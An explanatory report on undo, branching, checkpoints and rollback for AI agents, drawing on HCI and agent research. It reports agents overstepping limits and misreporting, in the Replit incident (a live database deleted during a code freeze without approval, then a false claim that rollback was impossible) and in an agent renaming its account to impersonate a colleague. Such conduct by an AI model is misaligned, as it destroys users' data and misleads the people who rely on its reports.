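# Interfaces that let people change direction when working with AI: undo, branching, direct editing and revisable rationales

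## Why goals change during work with AI

People who use AI to write, plan, program or design often change their minds partway through about what they want. How hard it is to change direction depends partly on the interface. Undo reverses a step. Branching starts a second line of work from an earlier point and keeps the first intact. Direct editing lets a person change a sentence or a table cell themselves instead of describing the change in a written prompt. A revisable rationale lists the reasons, assumptions and rejected options behind a choice so that a person can correct them. These features matter most when the AI is an agent, which carries out a task in several steps using tools such as files, browsers or email, because an agent can do a lot of work toward a goal before anyone looks at the result.

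Suppose an organiser asks an agent to plan a conference in her field. The agent draws up a budget and a programme, books a venue and emails several speakers. When she reads the programme and sees two days of talks, she realises that she wants a small workshop where twenty people work on one problem. The agent followed her request, and she could hardly have made a better one at the start, because she didn't know she wanted a workshop until she saw the conference programme.

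### Discovering the goal through the work

Planning theorists described this difficulty long before language models existed. In *Dilemmas in a general theory of planning*, Rittel and Webber (1973) used "wicked" for social policy problems that nobody can describe definitively, and contrasted them with the "tame" problems that science handles well. A wicked problem has no objective answer, and a policy that responds to one cannot be meaningfully correct or false. Planning a conference is a far smaller problem, but there too no test can show that the plan is right. The organiser has to judge it herself, and her judgement forms as the plan takes shape.

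Designers also change their goals as they work. In *Creativity in the design process*, Dorst and Cross (2001) gave nine industrial designers, each with at least five years of professional experience, two and a half hours to design a litter disposal system for a new Dutch train. The designers thought aloud while two cameras recorded them. None of them treated the brief as fixed. Twenty-six minutes in, one designer thought of replacing the bins with a hole in the train floor. He asked whether that fell outside the assignment, then remembered that the train's toilets were already a litter system of sorts, and was shocked to learn that they opened straight onto the rails. He took on the new goal of changing that as well, and began designing a container that would suck in and compress all the litter. Another designer's task expanded from a bin to a whole system for getting litter off the train.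 It narrowed when he kept the existing emptying method, and again when he ran short of time and dropped an idea for combining the bin with the seat.

In Dorst and Cross's account, problem and solution develop together. A first idea for a solution changes the designer's view of the problem, and the revised problem then changes the solution. Five design teachers independently judged the designs and gave the two designers above the highest overall marks. We can't conclude from nine people in a laboratory that redefining the brief caused the better designs, especially since all nine reinterpreted it to some degree. But the recordings are evidence against treating a shifting goal as a sign of poor preparation. *Collaborative Problem-solution Co-evolution in Creative Design*, a later study of design teams at work, also regularly found episodes in which problem and solution developed together, and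 these occurred alongside expressions of uncertainty.

People also revise their goals in response to an AI system's output. In *Intentmaking and Sensemaking*, Bäuerle, Wagner and colleagues (2026) coined the word "intentmaking" for discovering, framing and refining a problem specification by interacting with an AI system. Its counterpart, sensemaking, is interpreting the system's output. Their evidence comes from 11 mathematicians who used AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system in which language models repeatedly rewrite a program to improve its score. Over three months, the mathematicians created more than 2,300 experiments. For each experiment, an assistant drafts a problem description, a simple first program and a function that scores every candidate, all from a short prompt. Most participants gave the assistant very little information. One deliberately spent little time on the first description,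 expecting that it would be easier to correct the assistant's guess. Another assumed the setup would need changing and said, "I don't want to start over."

Many of these mathematicians' revisions reworded the goal without changing it. One participant's search stalled because the score didn't show whether a new attempt was heading in the right direction. The participant and a member of the development team worked out a partial score, with a high penalty for missing edges, so that near misses would earn some credit. Other revisions closed loopholes. In one case, the system had raised a score by creating a new kind of list and redefining its length. The study is therefore better evidence that people sharpen a goal by trying it out than that they abandon one goal for another, as in the organiser's case. It also had no comparison group, and Bäuerle and colleagues built the system they were studying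 and helped participants frame their first problems.

### The gulfs of execution, evaluation and envisioning

*Direct Manipulation Interfaces*, by Hutchins, Hollan and Norman, describes two gaps between a person's purpose and a system's behaviour. The gulf of execution is the distance between what a person intends and the actions the system offers. The organiser faces it when she wants to sort venues by price and cannot find the command. The gulf of evaluation is the distance between what the system displays and the person's understanding of it. She faces it when she looks at a budget total and cannot tell what it includes.

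In *Bridging the Gulf of Envisioning*, Subramonyam, Pea and colleagues (2023) describe a third gulf, alongside those of execution and evaluation. They argue that language models narrow the gulf of execution, since people can ask for things in ordinary words, but may widen the gulf of evaluation, since the same prompt can produce many different outputs. The gulf of envisioning is the distance between a person's initial intentions and a prompt written with foresight about how the model could meet them well. In their example of a retirement toast, "Write a toast for Taylor" is a poor instruction because it omits that Taylor is a best friend, that the toast should last about five minutes, and that it should be funny and mention golf.

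Subramonyam and colleagues divide the gulf into three gaps. People may not know what the task should be (the capability gap), how to put it to the model (the instruction gap), or what to expect of the output (the intentionality gap). The intentionality gap explains the most about the organiser. If she plans an event herself, she makes hundreds of small choices, and by the end she has standards for judging the plan. If she states only the goal, she has to judge a finished document without those standards, and will struggle to say whether or how it could be better. People also remember things while doing a task that they miss when only describing it. Subramonyam and colleagues give the example of explaining how to make a peanut butter and jelly sandwich without making one.

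People often leave too much out of a prompt and get a disappointing result, as *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) notes. One remedy is to think harder before asking, which lets people form their intentions without interference from the model's suggestions. But this is tiring, and people tend to skip it when a satisfactory answer will do. The mathematicians mostly started with a guess and corrected it. This was practical because their system let them run a quick test before launching a full search that might take days and thousands of calls to a language model. Whether to specify first or try first depends largely on how much time and computation a wrong first try would waste.

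### Premature commitment and viscosity

Green (1989), in *Cognitive Dimensions of Notations*, gave designers a vocabulary for what makes it hard to change direction. He drew on studies of programmers, writers and engineers, which showed that people seldom work smoothly from the top of a task to the bottom. They mix large decisions with small ones and keep returning to earlier parts, so that, in his phrase, "design is redesign". Some tools make this harder. Green uses the term "premature commitment" for having to decide before the necessary information exists. He imagines a word processor that, when first opened, demands the exact number of pages its user is going to write. "Viscosity" is his term for how much work a change takes.

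*Cognitive Dimensions of Information Artefacts* (Green and Blackwell, 1998) distinguishes two forms of viscosity. In the first, what the user thinks of as a single change requires many separate actions, as when somebody converts American spelling to British by hand throughout a long document. In the second, a single change creates other problems to fix, as when moving one class in a school timetable means rearranging everything else. Green and Blackwell write that the worst trouble comes when viscosity is combined with premature commitment, because the user has to guess early and then finds the guess hard to correct. People in that position often live with the bad guess. Green and Blackwell cite an observation by Fischer about people working together on hypertext (linked documents), who could think of better structures but kept inadequate ones because changing them took too much effort.

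Some viscosity is useful. It can encourage people to think before they act and stop a small slip from turning into a disaster, which is why Green and Blackwell would want more of it in safety-critical systems. The organiser would probably welcome a little friction before an email goes out to a speaker. But Green and Blackwell class viscosity as harmful for exploratory design, where nobody knows the desired end state in advance, and her planning is exploratory in this sense.

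Users report viscosity in chats with language models, even though they can request any change in a sentence. In *Conversations in Space*, Amin, Adatepe and colleagues (2026) questioned eight people who use such systems intensively at work. One was afraid to ask for changes to an output that was 90 percent right, in case the revision spoiled the part that worked. Another said that trying a different approach meant copying everything into a new chat, which took about five minutes each time. Eight heavy users are a small and unusual group, but a mathematician in the AlphaEvolve study similarly complained that asking the assistant to update one function sometimes destroyed the rest of the scoring code. This is the timetable problem again, except that here the tool that makes the change also causes the damage.

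### How a goal settles unnoticed

Unlike Green's imaginary word processor, an AI system rarely requires the user to make early decisions. It accepts a vague request and makes those decisions itself, out of the user's sight. The organiser did not say how many people would attend, for how long, or in what format. The agent needs these details to prepare a budget, so it assumes likely values: 200 people, two days, a lecture theatre. The organiser never chooses the figure of 200 and may not even realise that there was a choice to make.

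When an AI produces a complete, neatly laid out conference budget, the organiser may trim the catering line without reconsidering the conference itself. Subramonyam and colleagues warn that people who have seen a first output may anchor on it and refine its details, which is a form of fixation (staying with an early idea to the neglect of others). They suspect that people with less developed intentions are more prone to it.

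Meanwhile, the later steps depend on the guess. The programme fills two days because the budget paid for two days. The venue has 200 seats, and the emails give speakers a date and a slot. Green and Blackwell call this kind of link a hidden dependency, in which one part relies on another and the reliance is not fully visible. Their standard example is a spreadsheet, where a cell does not show which other cells use its value. Similarly, the venue confirmation does not show that it depends on an attendance figure that no person chose.

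Speed makes all this more likely. A human assistant might spend days on the same work and would probably come back with questions, so the organiser's idea of the event could change while the plans were still easy to revise. An agent may finish before she has read the budget. Each step in this argument is plausible, but Subramonyam and colleagues offer a theory and did not measure how often people adopt a model's assumptions without noticing. The agent could interrupt the sequence by asking for the headcount or by working in a plan mode, where it proposes steps for review before changing anything. Either would help an organiser who already knew the answer, but this one would quite possibly have said 200.

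She therefore needs a way to change her mind after the work has begun, and doing so gets much harder at certain moments. Commitment is the point after which changing a goal is noticeably harder. Green and Blackwell mention an engineering workplace that openly announced this point by saying that a design had "congealed". The organiser's agent passed it without any announcement, somewhere between the programme, which it could rewrite in a minute, and the booking, which required a deposit. The emails made changing the goal harder still, because speakers had read them.

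Undo would let her reverse the steps that assumed a conference, as far as the venue and speakers allow. Branching would let her start a workshop plan from the point before the budget, while keeping the conference plan in case she returns to it. Direct editing would let her change 200 to 20 in the plan herself, without prompting the agent and risking other changes. A revisable rationale would show her that the agent picked the venue for its 200 seats and let her replace that assumption, so the agent could reconsider the choices that depend on it.

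## Undo within a document or project

Suppose the organiser realises she wants a workshop when the agent has produced only a budget spreadsheet, a programme and some draft emails to speakers, all still in her project folder. No deposit or email has gone out, so undo could in principle reverse all of the work. How much she can actually recover depends on how the software records the work and how much of it counts as a single step.

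### How undo and redo work

An editor with undo keeps an ordered list of the user's commands. When the user presses undo, the editor reverses the last one. It can apply an inverse operation, such as deleting a word the user inserted, or restore a snapshot, which is a copy of the document from before the command. Inverse operations need little storage, but the programmer has to supply one for every command, and some commands destroy the information needed to reverse them. Blurring a photograph does this, since many different sharp pictures could produce the same blur. Snapshots work for any command but take up more space.

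Redo requires a record of what undo removed. *Reflections on Undo* describes an influential model by Archer, Conway and Schneider that uses three lists. The user history records everything the user has done. The active script holds the commands that produce the current document, and the pending script holds those that undo has removed and redo can restore. If the organiser types a title, adds a lunch break and deletes a talk, pressing undo once moves the deletion from the active script to the pending script, and the talk reappears.

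Recovering earlier work gets harder when she undoes something and then makes a new change. Say the programme starts in state A, with two days of talks. She adds a panel, which gives state B, and then a poster session, which gives state C. She undoes both additions to return to A and cuts the second day, which gives state D. Most applications use linear undo. Myers, Lai and colleagues explain in *Selective Undo Support for Painting Applications* that linear undo discards the undone commands as soon as the user issues a new one. Her history now runs from A to D, and redo cannot bring back B or C. In a tree, A has two branches, one leading through B to C and the other to D, so she can still return to the version with the poster session.

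A tree keeps the whole edit history, but people have to understand its structure to use it. Myers and colleagues criticize an early tree-based design for this, since removing one old command meant undoing several steps, skipping one and redoing the rest. They also found that nobody in their studies had used or heard of a Photoshop setting, off by default, that keeps undone operations after a new change.

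Some AI tools now build the tree without the user having to manage it. Replit's *Checkpoints and Rollbacks* describes how this works on its platform for building apps with an AI agent. A user who goes back to an earlier checkpoint (a saved state of the work) can go forward again until she changes something, which moves the later checkpoints to an alternate branch of the history. In the organiser's case, B and C would survive on that branch after she made D, though continuing both lines of work in parallel requires further features.

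### Undoing one step and keeping the rest

Linear and tree histories both return the user to a whole earlier state, but people often want to remove one old change and keep everything that followed. Berlage (1994) pointed out in *A selective undo mechanism for graphical user interfaces based on command objects* that linear undo cannot do this. His alternative, selective undo, applies the reverse of a chosen command to the current document and leaves later commands alone.

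People seem to need selective undo. Myers and colleagues interviewed nine frequent Photoshop users and gave them tasks from an imaginary, indecisive boss, who asked for a change, then for other work, and then for the first change to be reversed. Participants who had foreseen the reversal put the item on its own layer, but the others usually started again from scratch. Six of the nine expected to use selective undo frequently or almost every day, while the other three thought layers or saved copies were enough.

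Programmers also need selective undo, though less often than ordinary undo. Yoon and Myers (2014), in *A longitudinal study of programmers' backtracking*, analysed 1,460 hours of editing logs from 21 people. They returned code to an earlier state 10.3 times an hour on average, and ordinary undo could not have performed 9.5 percent of those reversals, or about one an hour. Yoon and Myers (2015), in *Supporting Selective Undo in a Code Editor*, addressed this problem with Azurite, which *Visualization of fine-grained code change history* describes as a plug-in for the Eclipse code editor. Programmers can move along a timeline of their changes, search it and choose which edits to undo.

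Selective undo can break later steps that rely on the one the user removes. Suppose the agent enters an expected attendance of 200 in a new row of the budget, writes a formula that multiplies this number by the price of lunch, and then formats the page. The organiser wants to undo only the first step. If the spreadsheet deletes the attendance row, the lunch formula refers to a cell that no longer exists and shows an error. The software could refuse her request, warn her and let her repair the formula, or remove the formula as well. Cass and Fernandes take the last approach in *Modeling Dependencies for Cascading Selective Undo*. They model which commands depend on which, so that undoing one can also undo those that need it. Azurite leaves more to the programmer, who can resolve conflicts by hand.

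Even when selective undo causes no error, people's expectations of it can be inconsistent. Myers and colleagues contrast two models. The inverse model, which Berlage and Azurite use, adds a reversing command to the end of the history. The script model reruns the history without the chosen command. Interviewers showed participants a picture in which a user had drawn a star and then copied it, and asked what should happen if the user undid drawing the original. All nine expected the copies to stay, as they would under the inverse model. But when the user had also recoloured the star before copying it, all but one expected that undoing the recolouring would change the copies too, which happens only under the script model. Once the interviewers pointed out the inconsistency, most participants agreed that their preference depended on the situation.

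Software can trace the dependencies in a formula because the formula refers to the cells it uses. Much of the text a language model writes has no such references. If the agent put lunch in the main hall because it assumed 200 guests, nothing in that sentence of the programme refers to the attendance row. Undoing the change to that row, even with cascading, leaves lunch for twenty people in the main hall. This is the hidden dependency that Green and Blackwell described, and it makes selective undo less reliable for AI-written plans than for spreadsheets.

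### Choosing how much to undo

In a conventional editor, each undo step usually reverses a small action, such as typing a word or moving a picture. One prompt to an AI system can make hundreds of changes. If the organiser writes "make this a workshop for twenty people", the agent may alter the attendance figure, forty budget lines, the whole programme and every draft email. If she likes the new programme but not the new budget, undoing the prompt would remove both. Undoing only the budget file would keep the new programme, but the restored budget would include two days of talks that the programme no longer has. She could also review the changes one at a time, which would give her the most control but take the most reading.

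*Review and revert agent changes* explains how programmers can review and undo the Copilot agent's edits in Visual Studio Code, Microsoft's code editor. The editor marks the edits as pending, and programmers can keep or undo a single change, all changes in a file, or every change without affecting the conversation. The edits are already on disk, so programmers can run the program with them before deciding.

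In sessions that support it, she can also rewrite an earlier request. The editor then reverses the file changes from that request and all later ones, and sends the new wording to the model. As in the script model, she changes a past step and the work starts again from there. But the later requests do not run again, and rerunning them might not reproduce the old work because a model's answers vary. If she prefers the first version, she needs a saved copy of it.

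### What checkpoints in coding tools restore

Most coding agents handle larger reversals with checkpoints. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, saves one before each prompt. Gemini CLI, Google's command-line agent, saves one each time the user approves a tool call that will change a file, according to *Checkpointing*. A single prompt can lead to many such calls, so the user can return to a point partway through the agent's work. After a restore, Gemini CLI offers the stored call again, and the user can run it, modify it or ignore it. The feature is off by default. In Cursor, an AI code editor, checkpoints covered only the agent's changes as of July 2025. A forum reply in *Cursor 3* indicates that the newer version still creates them at each prompt that leads to code changes.

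| Tool | When it saves | What a restore brings back | Main gaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visual Studio Code | Before each request | Affected files and the conversation | Completed terminal commands; changes to outside services |
| Claude Code | Before each prompt | Files, conversation or both | Files changed by terminal commands; most edits by subagents; linked files |
| Gemini CLI | Before each approved file-changing tool call | All project files and the conversation | Off by default |
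| Replit | At milestones in the agent's work | Files, settings and conversation; the development database if the user selects it | The live app's database, which needs a separate procedure |
| Cursor | At each prompt that leads to code changes | The agent's file changes | The user's manual edits |

The conversation is part of the context, the text and files the model uses to produce its next output. If the organiser restores her files but keeps the conversation, the earlier talk of 200 delegates and a lecture theatre stays in the context and may make the next plan more like a conference, but her explanation of why she wants a workshop stays too. If she also restores the conversation to the point before the budget, she removes both. Claude Code lets her choose, and when she rewinds the conversation it puts her original prompt back in the input box for her to edit. She would have to add anything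 she has learned since then.

Claude Code's checkpoints track edits made with its own file-editing tools, but rewinding does not reverse changes an agent makes by running terminal commands. It also usually fails to undo the work of subagents, which are helper agents that take on part of a task. A rewind can therefore leave some files in their old state and others in their new one. The organiser might recover the earlier conference programme but still have a contact list that a terminal command had cut to twenty names. According to a forum reply in *Restore Checkpoint not an option*, Cursor deliberately shows no restore button for agents working in the cloud, because their changes happen on a remote machine.

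If a tool tracks only the agent's changes, the organiser can't use it to recover a paragraph that she rewrote by hand and now regrets changing. Gemini CLI instead restores a full snapshot, returning every project file to its saved state, so it would also erase any good paragraphs she had written since then. The guidance for both Claude Code and Cursor is to keep a permanent history in separate version control software such as Git, which many programmers already use but an event organiser working on a budget probably doesn't.

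### Microsoft's advice on correcting AI systems

Guideline 9 of Microsoft's guidelines for human-AI interaction, on efficient correction, calls on designers to make it easy to edit, refine or recover when the system is wrong. *Pattern 9C* applies this to undo. When a system automatically alters a user's input and might be mistaken, the designer should tell the user about the change and provide a way to reverse it. The common pitfalls Microsoft lists include leaving people unsure whether they can correct the system, how to do so, or which output a correction applies to.

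That last pitfall is much worse with agents than with autocorrect, where the user can see which word undo will change back. After an agent has changed four files over six prompts, an "undo" button could mean several things, so the interface needs to show what will disappear before the user confirms.

Microsoft also cautions that repeatedly correcting an AI system can take more effort than doing the task by hand, and suggests letting people turn off a feature that needs frequent correction. But the pattern is for cases where the system got something wrong. The organiser's agent did what she asked and then her goal changed, so turning it off would not help her. She needs undo that doesn't treat every reversal as evidence of an error, particularly if the system also learns from corrections, as Microsoft recommends. Otherwise, the agent could wrongly learn from her reversal that its conference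 budget was bad.

### Whether undo encourages exploration

Designers often justify undo by arguing that people try more things when they can take them back. Myers and colleagues cite earlier research in which users who could undo were more comfortable exploring and trying new commands. Companies make similar promises about AI agents. Replit advertises "fearless experimentation", and Gemini CLI's documentation presents checkpoints as a way to experiment safely. Neither product's documentation includes measurements of how people behave with and without checkpoints.

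The older findings may not apply to agents. Trying an unfamiliar command in a drawing program takes a second, and the person sees the result at once. Trying a new direction with an agent may take minutes, and the person may then have to read a lot before she knows whether to undo it. Undo makes it easier to go back but doesn't reduce the time needed to decide whether to. Researchers could test the effect of undo by giving people the same agent with and without checkpoints, then comparing how many different directions they tried and how good the final work was.

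### Satisfaction with choices that stay open

There is also evidence that being able to change a choice can make people less happy with it. In *Decisions and Revisions* (Gilbert and Ebert, 2002), Harvard students in a photography course took pictures that meant something to them, printed two, and had to give one print away. The experimenter told some students that they could swap the prints during the next few days, and told the others that their choice was final. A few days later, students with a final choice had grown fonder of the print they kept, relative to the other one, than students who could still swap (p = .03). The gap was still there about a week later, after the chance to swap had expired, although the statistical evidence was weaker (p = .06). A separate group, asked to predict their feelings, expected the chance to swap to make no difference.

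The students in this first study knew the rules before they chose, so those with a final choice may have chosen more carefully. Gilbert and Ebert therefore ran a second study with 60 students and nine art posters. Each student ranked the posters and then chose either their third or fourth favourite to take home. The experimenter told them only afterwards whether they could exchange it within the next month. Fifteen minutes later, the 14 students who could not exchange their poster ranked it about 0.7 of a place higher on average. The 15 who could exchange it showed no such rise. In a third study, 89 students read a description of the poster experiment, and 66 percent said they would prefer to be in the version that allowed exchanges.

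Gilbert and Ebert argue that people look for the good in an outcome once they are stuck with it, and keep looking for flaws while they can still change it. The results fit this explanation, but the groups were small and the main effects barely reached conventional statistical significance. The first study also excluded the one student who asked to swap prints, and that student may have been the kind of person who benefits from the option to swap.

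The result applies only partly to drafts and plans. The students could exchange a print or poster but not improve it, so looking for flaws did little except make them dissatisfied, whereas finding flaws in a draft helps people improve it. Gilbert and Ebert also measured how much students liked what they had, not whether they had chosen well. They accept that the option to change is valuable when people can't foresee the consequences of a decision and could easily make a terrible mistake. The organiser is in much the same position before she has read the programme.

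Their finding applies better at the end of her work, when she has two finished designs for the invitation and likes them about equally. She might well be happier then if she picked one and deleted the other. The finding is also a reason to distrust her contentment if the agent has made the conference hard to undo. She may come to like the conference because she is stuck with it, even if a workshop would have been better.

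## Undo when an agent acts on outside systems

Suppose the organiser's agent keeps working while she is busy. By the time she reads the programme, the agent has paid a deposit on the 200-seat venue and emailed eight speakers, three of whom have replied. Restoring her project folder would bring back the old files, but the venue would still have her deposit and the speakers would still expect a conference.

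### Restorable, compensable and irreversible actions

How far the organiser can go back depends on what each action changed. A restorable action changes something that software has saved a copy of, such as a file in a snapshot. A compensable action can't be erased, but a compensating action can offset it, as when the venue cancels a booking for a fee. An irreversible action has effects that nothing can remove. If a speaker spent an afternoon preparing a talk after a mistaken invitation, the organiser can send a correction but can't give him back the time.

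| What the agent did | Class | What the organiser can do now |
|---|---|---|
| Rewrote the programme | Restorable | Restore the earlier file |
| Wrote an email and left it in drafts | Restorable | Edit or delete the draft |
| Booked the venue | Compensable | Cancel and lose the deposit |
| Sent an email that a speaker has read | Irreversible | Explain and apologise |

An action can become harder to undo over time. An email can be restored while it is still a draft, but not undone once somebody reads it. A booking may be free to cancel until Friday and expensive to cancel after that. Undoing an action also depends on having access to the system where it happened. In IT Brew's *How reversible is an agentic mistake?*, Devvret Rishi of the security company Rubrik, which sells a rewind feature for agents, warns that bank transfers and other actions outside a company's own systems are harder to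 undo.

A reversible action can also stay in place because nobody knows about it. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent in a simulated software company that had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where some code was. The agent renamed the account it was using to "Alex Turner", sent its question to somebody else, and then waited 81 turns for a reply. Anyone could have reversed this in a few seconds, but the account was still renamed when the run ended. Restoring the agent's own state would not have changed the name back, because the company's chat system stored it.

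### Combining undo with limits on damage

In *GoEX*, Patil, Zhang and colleagues (2024) proposed pairing undo with damage confinement, which limits the harm an agent can do where undo is unavailable. They argue that people often find it easier to judge the result of an action than to check the action beforehand. For example, it is better to taste a cake than to check its recipe, though they accept that an audit report may be different because the process matters. Letting an agent act before anyone checks is reasonable only if its mistakes are reversible or small, and GoEx, their software for carrying out an agent's actions, is designed around this condition.

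GoEx can undo a change to a database in two ways. With versioning, it holds the change open until the user accepts or undoes it. The database guarantees that the undo will work, but this method is slower and other users may have to wait. With reversal, the change takes effect immediately and a language model writes a second command to reverse it. GoEx tries both commands on a small mock database and shows the user the outcome. A command that passes this test could still behave unexpectedly on the real data.

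An outside service such as Slack controls its own data, so GoEx relies on reversing actions there. It keeps a table of actions and the actions that reverse them, and asks the model to fill any gaps. Even simple pairs need care, because reversing "send messages" requires knowing how many messages to delete. After trying a new pair, GoEx records whether the reversal worked, so that the model can be "wrong at most once", though even one failure is too many for an email to eight speakers. Developers who need a guarantee can fill in the table themselves and restrict the agent to the actions it lists.

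Patil and colleagues count deleting a sent Slack message as undo, but somebody may have read it first, so treating the deletion as a compensating action is safer. Deleting an email from one's own inbox can be undone, because the software can copy the email beforehand and restore it later.

For actions that can't be undone, GoEx mainly restricts the agent's permissions. A user can let an agent read email but not send it. GoEx also looks for the name of a service in the user's prompt and gives the agent credentials only for that service, so a request to send a Slack message does not give it access to the user's bank account. This crude limit would not stop the agent from sending the wrong Slack message, and it would give little protection to the organiser, whose agent needs to contact speakers and pay for a venue. She would need finer limits, such as a spending cap or a list of people the agent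 may write to.

### Returning the agent and its files to the same moment

An agent's context has to match the state of the work. If the organiser restores only her files, the agent may refer to a workshop timetable that is no longer in the programme. If she restores only the context, the agent may add a second timetable because it has no record of the first.

In *AgentRewind*, Zhuang, Chen and colleagues (2026) built a system that rolls back an agent's context and files together. Before each model output, the system saves the context and the project folder as one checkpoint. When the agent gets stuck, it can ask for a list of earlier checkpoints, each with a summary of what happened next. It picks one and writes a note on what it has learned, such as which idea failed and what to try instead. The system restores that checkpoint, adds the note to the context, and lets the agent continue. It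 takes the earlier outputs from a log instead of running the old commands again, so going back does not resend an old email.

Zhuang and colleagues tested this on 82 engineering tasks, each with a hidden, ordered checklist of requirements. After a failed submission, the agent was told only the first requirement it had missed. With OpenAI's GPT-5.4 as the model, agents that continued from their current state completed 62.2 percent of the tasks. Agents that restarted from scratch with notes from earlier attempts completed 78.0 percent, and agents that could rewind completed 87.8 percent. With the smaller GPT-5.4 mini, the figures were 33.7, 43.1 and 51.2 percent, although the difference between the last two was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests.

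One of these tasks shows where the gain came from. The agent had to repair a library for astronomical image files and then catalogue a set of files, including six deliberately damaged ones that had to stay damaged. The agent used a wrong setting and overwrote all six with valid files. When it could only continue, it made new damaged files, but they did not match the originals. When it had to start over, it got the originals back but lost its repairs to the library, and it never met every requirement in 26 restarts. When it could rewind, it returned to the point before it began cataloguing, kept the repairs, changed the setting and finished the task.

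Zhuang and colleagues also tested the system with parts removed and found that a partial rollback can be worse than none. Agents succeeded 87.8 percent of the time with the full system and 62.2 percent when they could not rewind at all. Restoring the context but not the files lowered success to 43.9 percent, while restoring the files but not the context gave 65.9 percent. Restoring both without the note gave 51.2 percent, because the agent was more likely to repeat its mistake. These results are a reason for caution with tools that let users restore files and conversation separately, since the two may no longer match.

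The size of the benefit probably depends on the task. Zhuang and colleagues built the 82-task benchmark themselves, and its tasks include many operations that ordinary tools cannot undo, though every task can be solved without rollback. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, which another group built, rewinding raised success only from 78.7 to 83.1 percent. In both cases the agent received a failure signal from an automatic checker. The organiser has no such checker, since her plan became wrong only when she changed her mind.

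The note could still help her by restoring her explanation of why she wants a workshop, which rewinding the conversation also erases. Zhuang and colleagues tested notes about failed attempts, not changed goals, but the mechanism would be the same.

Going back often achieves little without new information. Wang and colleagues used a language model to assess 95 failed runs by teams of agents. It judged that restoring the agent's own state to just before the error would have been enough in 35. In 56, it traced the fault to the plan, the task description or a rule about when to stop, so the agent would have repeated it. The researchers had not yet checked these judgements against human ones. Still, the organiser's case fits the pattern. If she goes back to before the budget and the agent assumes 200 guests again, it will plan another conference.

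### Actions that survive a rollback

AgentRewind restores the agent's context and the project folder, but it does not reverse network requests or calls to outside services. After a rollback, the context therefore no longer matches what has happened outside the project. If the agent is restored to a point before the venue booking, its context contains no record of the deposit or the emails, and it may well book a second venue.

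*When Can Agents Safely Checkpoint, Fork, Restore, and Merge?* (Zheng, Song and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar case. A school wants to buy one laptop. Its agent saves a checkpoint, gets approval for the purchase, chooses a supplier and authorises payment. It then restores the checkpoint to look at a second supplier. The restored files contain no record of the approval or the payment, so the agent could ask for approval again or go ahead with the second supplier, and the school might end up paying for two laptops.

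The proposed solution is a record of past actions that the agent cannot change and a restore cannot erase. When the restored agent reaches the approval step again, the software recognises the request as the same one and reuses the earlier approval. The record has to show explicitly which requests refer to the same action, because a second request to "approve purchase 42" might be a repeat or need a new approval, and the wording alone doesn't show which.

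Before allowing a restore, Zheng and colleagues' software uses this record to list every way the task could still finish within the rules. It removes any that could make a required result impossible to reach. If none are left, it blocks the restore and gives a proof that no safe way to continue exists. The agent also cannot drop a required result by itself. If the school asked to keep both suppliers available, only the school can remove one. In the conference example, only the organiser, not the agent, could abandon the conference, and the new workshop plan would have to account for the venue she had already paid for.

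Zheng and colleagues checked the core of their method with Lean, a program that verifies mathematical proofs, and ran 19 tests on the software. The guarantee holds only if every action passes through the trusted software and somebody has written down the rules and required results in advance. A school's purchasing department may have such rules, but an organiser who is still deciding what kind of event she wants probably doesn't. The permanent record alone would still help her.

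Agents can also duplicate actions when nothing has been rolled back. If the venue's website accepts a booking but its confirmation never arrives, the agent may book again. Wang and colleagues cite a benchmark called UndoBench, in which retrying after a lost confirmation duplicated the outside effect in 53 percent of trials. The usual remedy is an idempotency key, a code attached to a request so that the service can recognise a repeat. In LIMBO, another benchmark they cite, attaching a key to every request cut duplicates from 28 to 4 percent. This is harder with agents than with ordinary software because the model writes the request afresh each time. If the software derives the key from the wording, a reworded request may get a different key and go through as a new booking.

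### The Replit database deletion

Recovery can also fail because the user believes something false about it. In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, founder of the business software community SaaStr, was testing Replit's coding agent. Fortune (2025) reported that the agent deleted a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies. Lemkin had declared a freeze on changes, and the agent had instructions not to proceed without human approval.

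The agent then told Lemkin that a rollback would not work. In a post reproduced by LatestLY, he wrote that Replit had claimed all versions of the database were gone. He tried anyway, and "the rollback did work". Fortune describes the recovery as manual, but a Replit spokesperson told IT Brew that checkpoints had reversed the deletion. The spokesperson said the agent had "hallucinated" that restoring was impossible.

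Replit's documentation could have given Lemkin good reason to try a rollback, though he could not have been sure that it would work. The Stack pointed out that the quick-start guide already listed database changes among the things a rollback would reverse. But the guide described a rollback of the development environment, where programmers build and test an app, and Lemkin had lost data from a live app.

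Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable and announced automatic separation of development and live databases, better rollback and a planning-only mode. Replit also made the agent search the company's documentation before answering questions about recovery. That should make its answers more accurate, but the user still depends on the agent that made the mistake. Lemkin told Fortune that, in hindsight, he would have challenged what the agent told him.

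The platform should show users what they can recover on a page that works without the agent, so that they don't have to challenge the agent to find out whether their data still exists. For the organiser, this page would list each checkpoint and what it covers, along with every payment, booking and sent message. It would also show what she can cancel, by when and at what cost. She should be able to restore or cancel from the same page. The software should compile the list from its record of the agent's actions, because the agent's own account may be wrong.

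### When to ask first and when to act

An agent could avoid some of these problems by asking before it acts, but each question takes the user's time. A simple calculation shows when asking is worth it. Let p be the chance that the user does not want the action, and d the chance that she notices in time to undo it. Let u be the loss from undoing an action, L the loss from an unwanted action that she misses, and a the loss from answering a question.

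If the agent acts first and the action is wanted, there is no extra cost. If the action is unwanted, the user pays u with probability d and L with probability 1 − d. Assuming that a question would catch every unwanted action, acting first is cheaper when

p[du + (1 − d)L] < a.

The figures in the table are illustrative and based on three assumptions: 5 percent of actions are unwanted, a missed mistake wastes an hour (3,600 seconds), and answering a question takes 10 seconds.

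| Action | Chance of noticing in time (d) | Cost of undoing (u) | Expected cost of acting first | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restorable, often noticed | 0.90 | 30 s | 19.4 s | Ask |
| Restorable, nearly always noticed | 0.99 | 30 s | 3.3 s | Act |
| Compensable, nearly always noticed | 0.99 | 1,200 s | 61.2 s | Ask |
| Irreversible | Noticing does not help | No undo | 180 s | Ask |

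With these numbers, acting first is better than asking in the two restorable cases once the user catches more than about 95 percent of unwanted actions. A good undo button is therefore not enough if she rarely sees what the agent did. For a compensable action, asking is better if undoing takes more than 200 seconds, even when she notices every mistake. For an irreversible action, the agent should ask unless the chance that she objects is below about 1 in 360.

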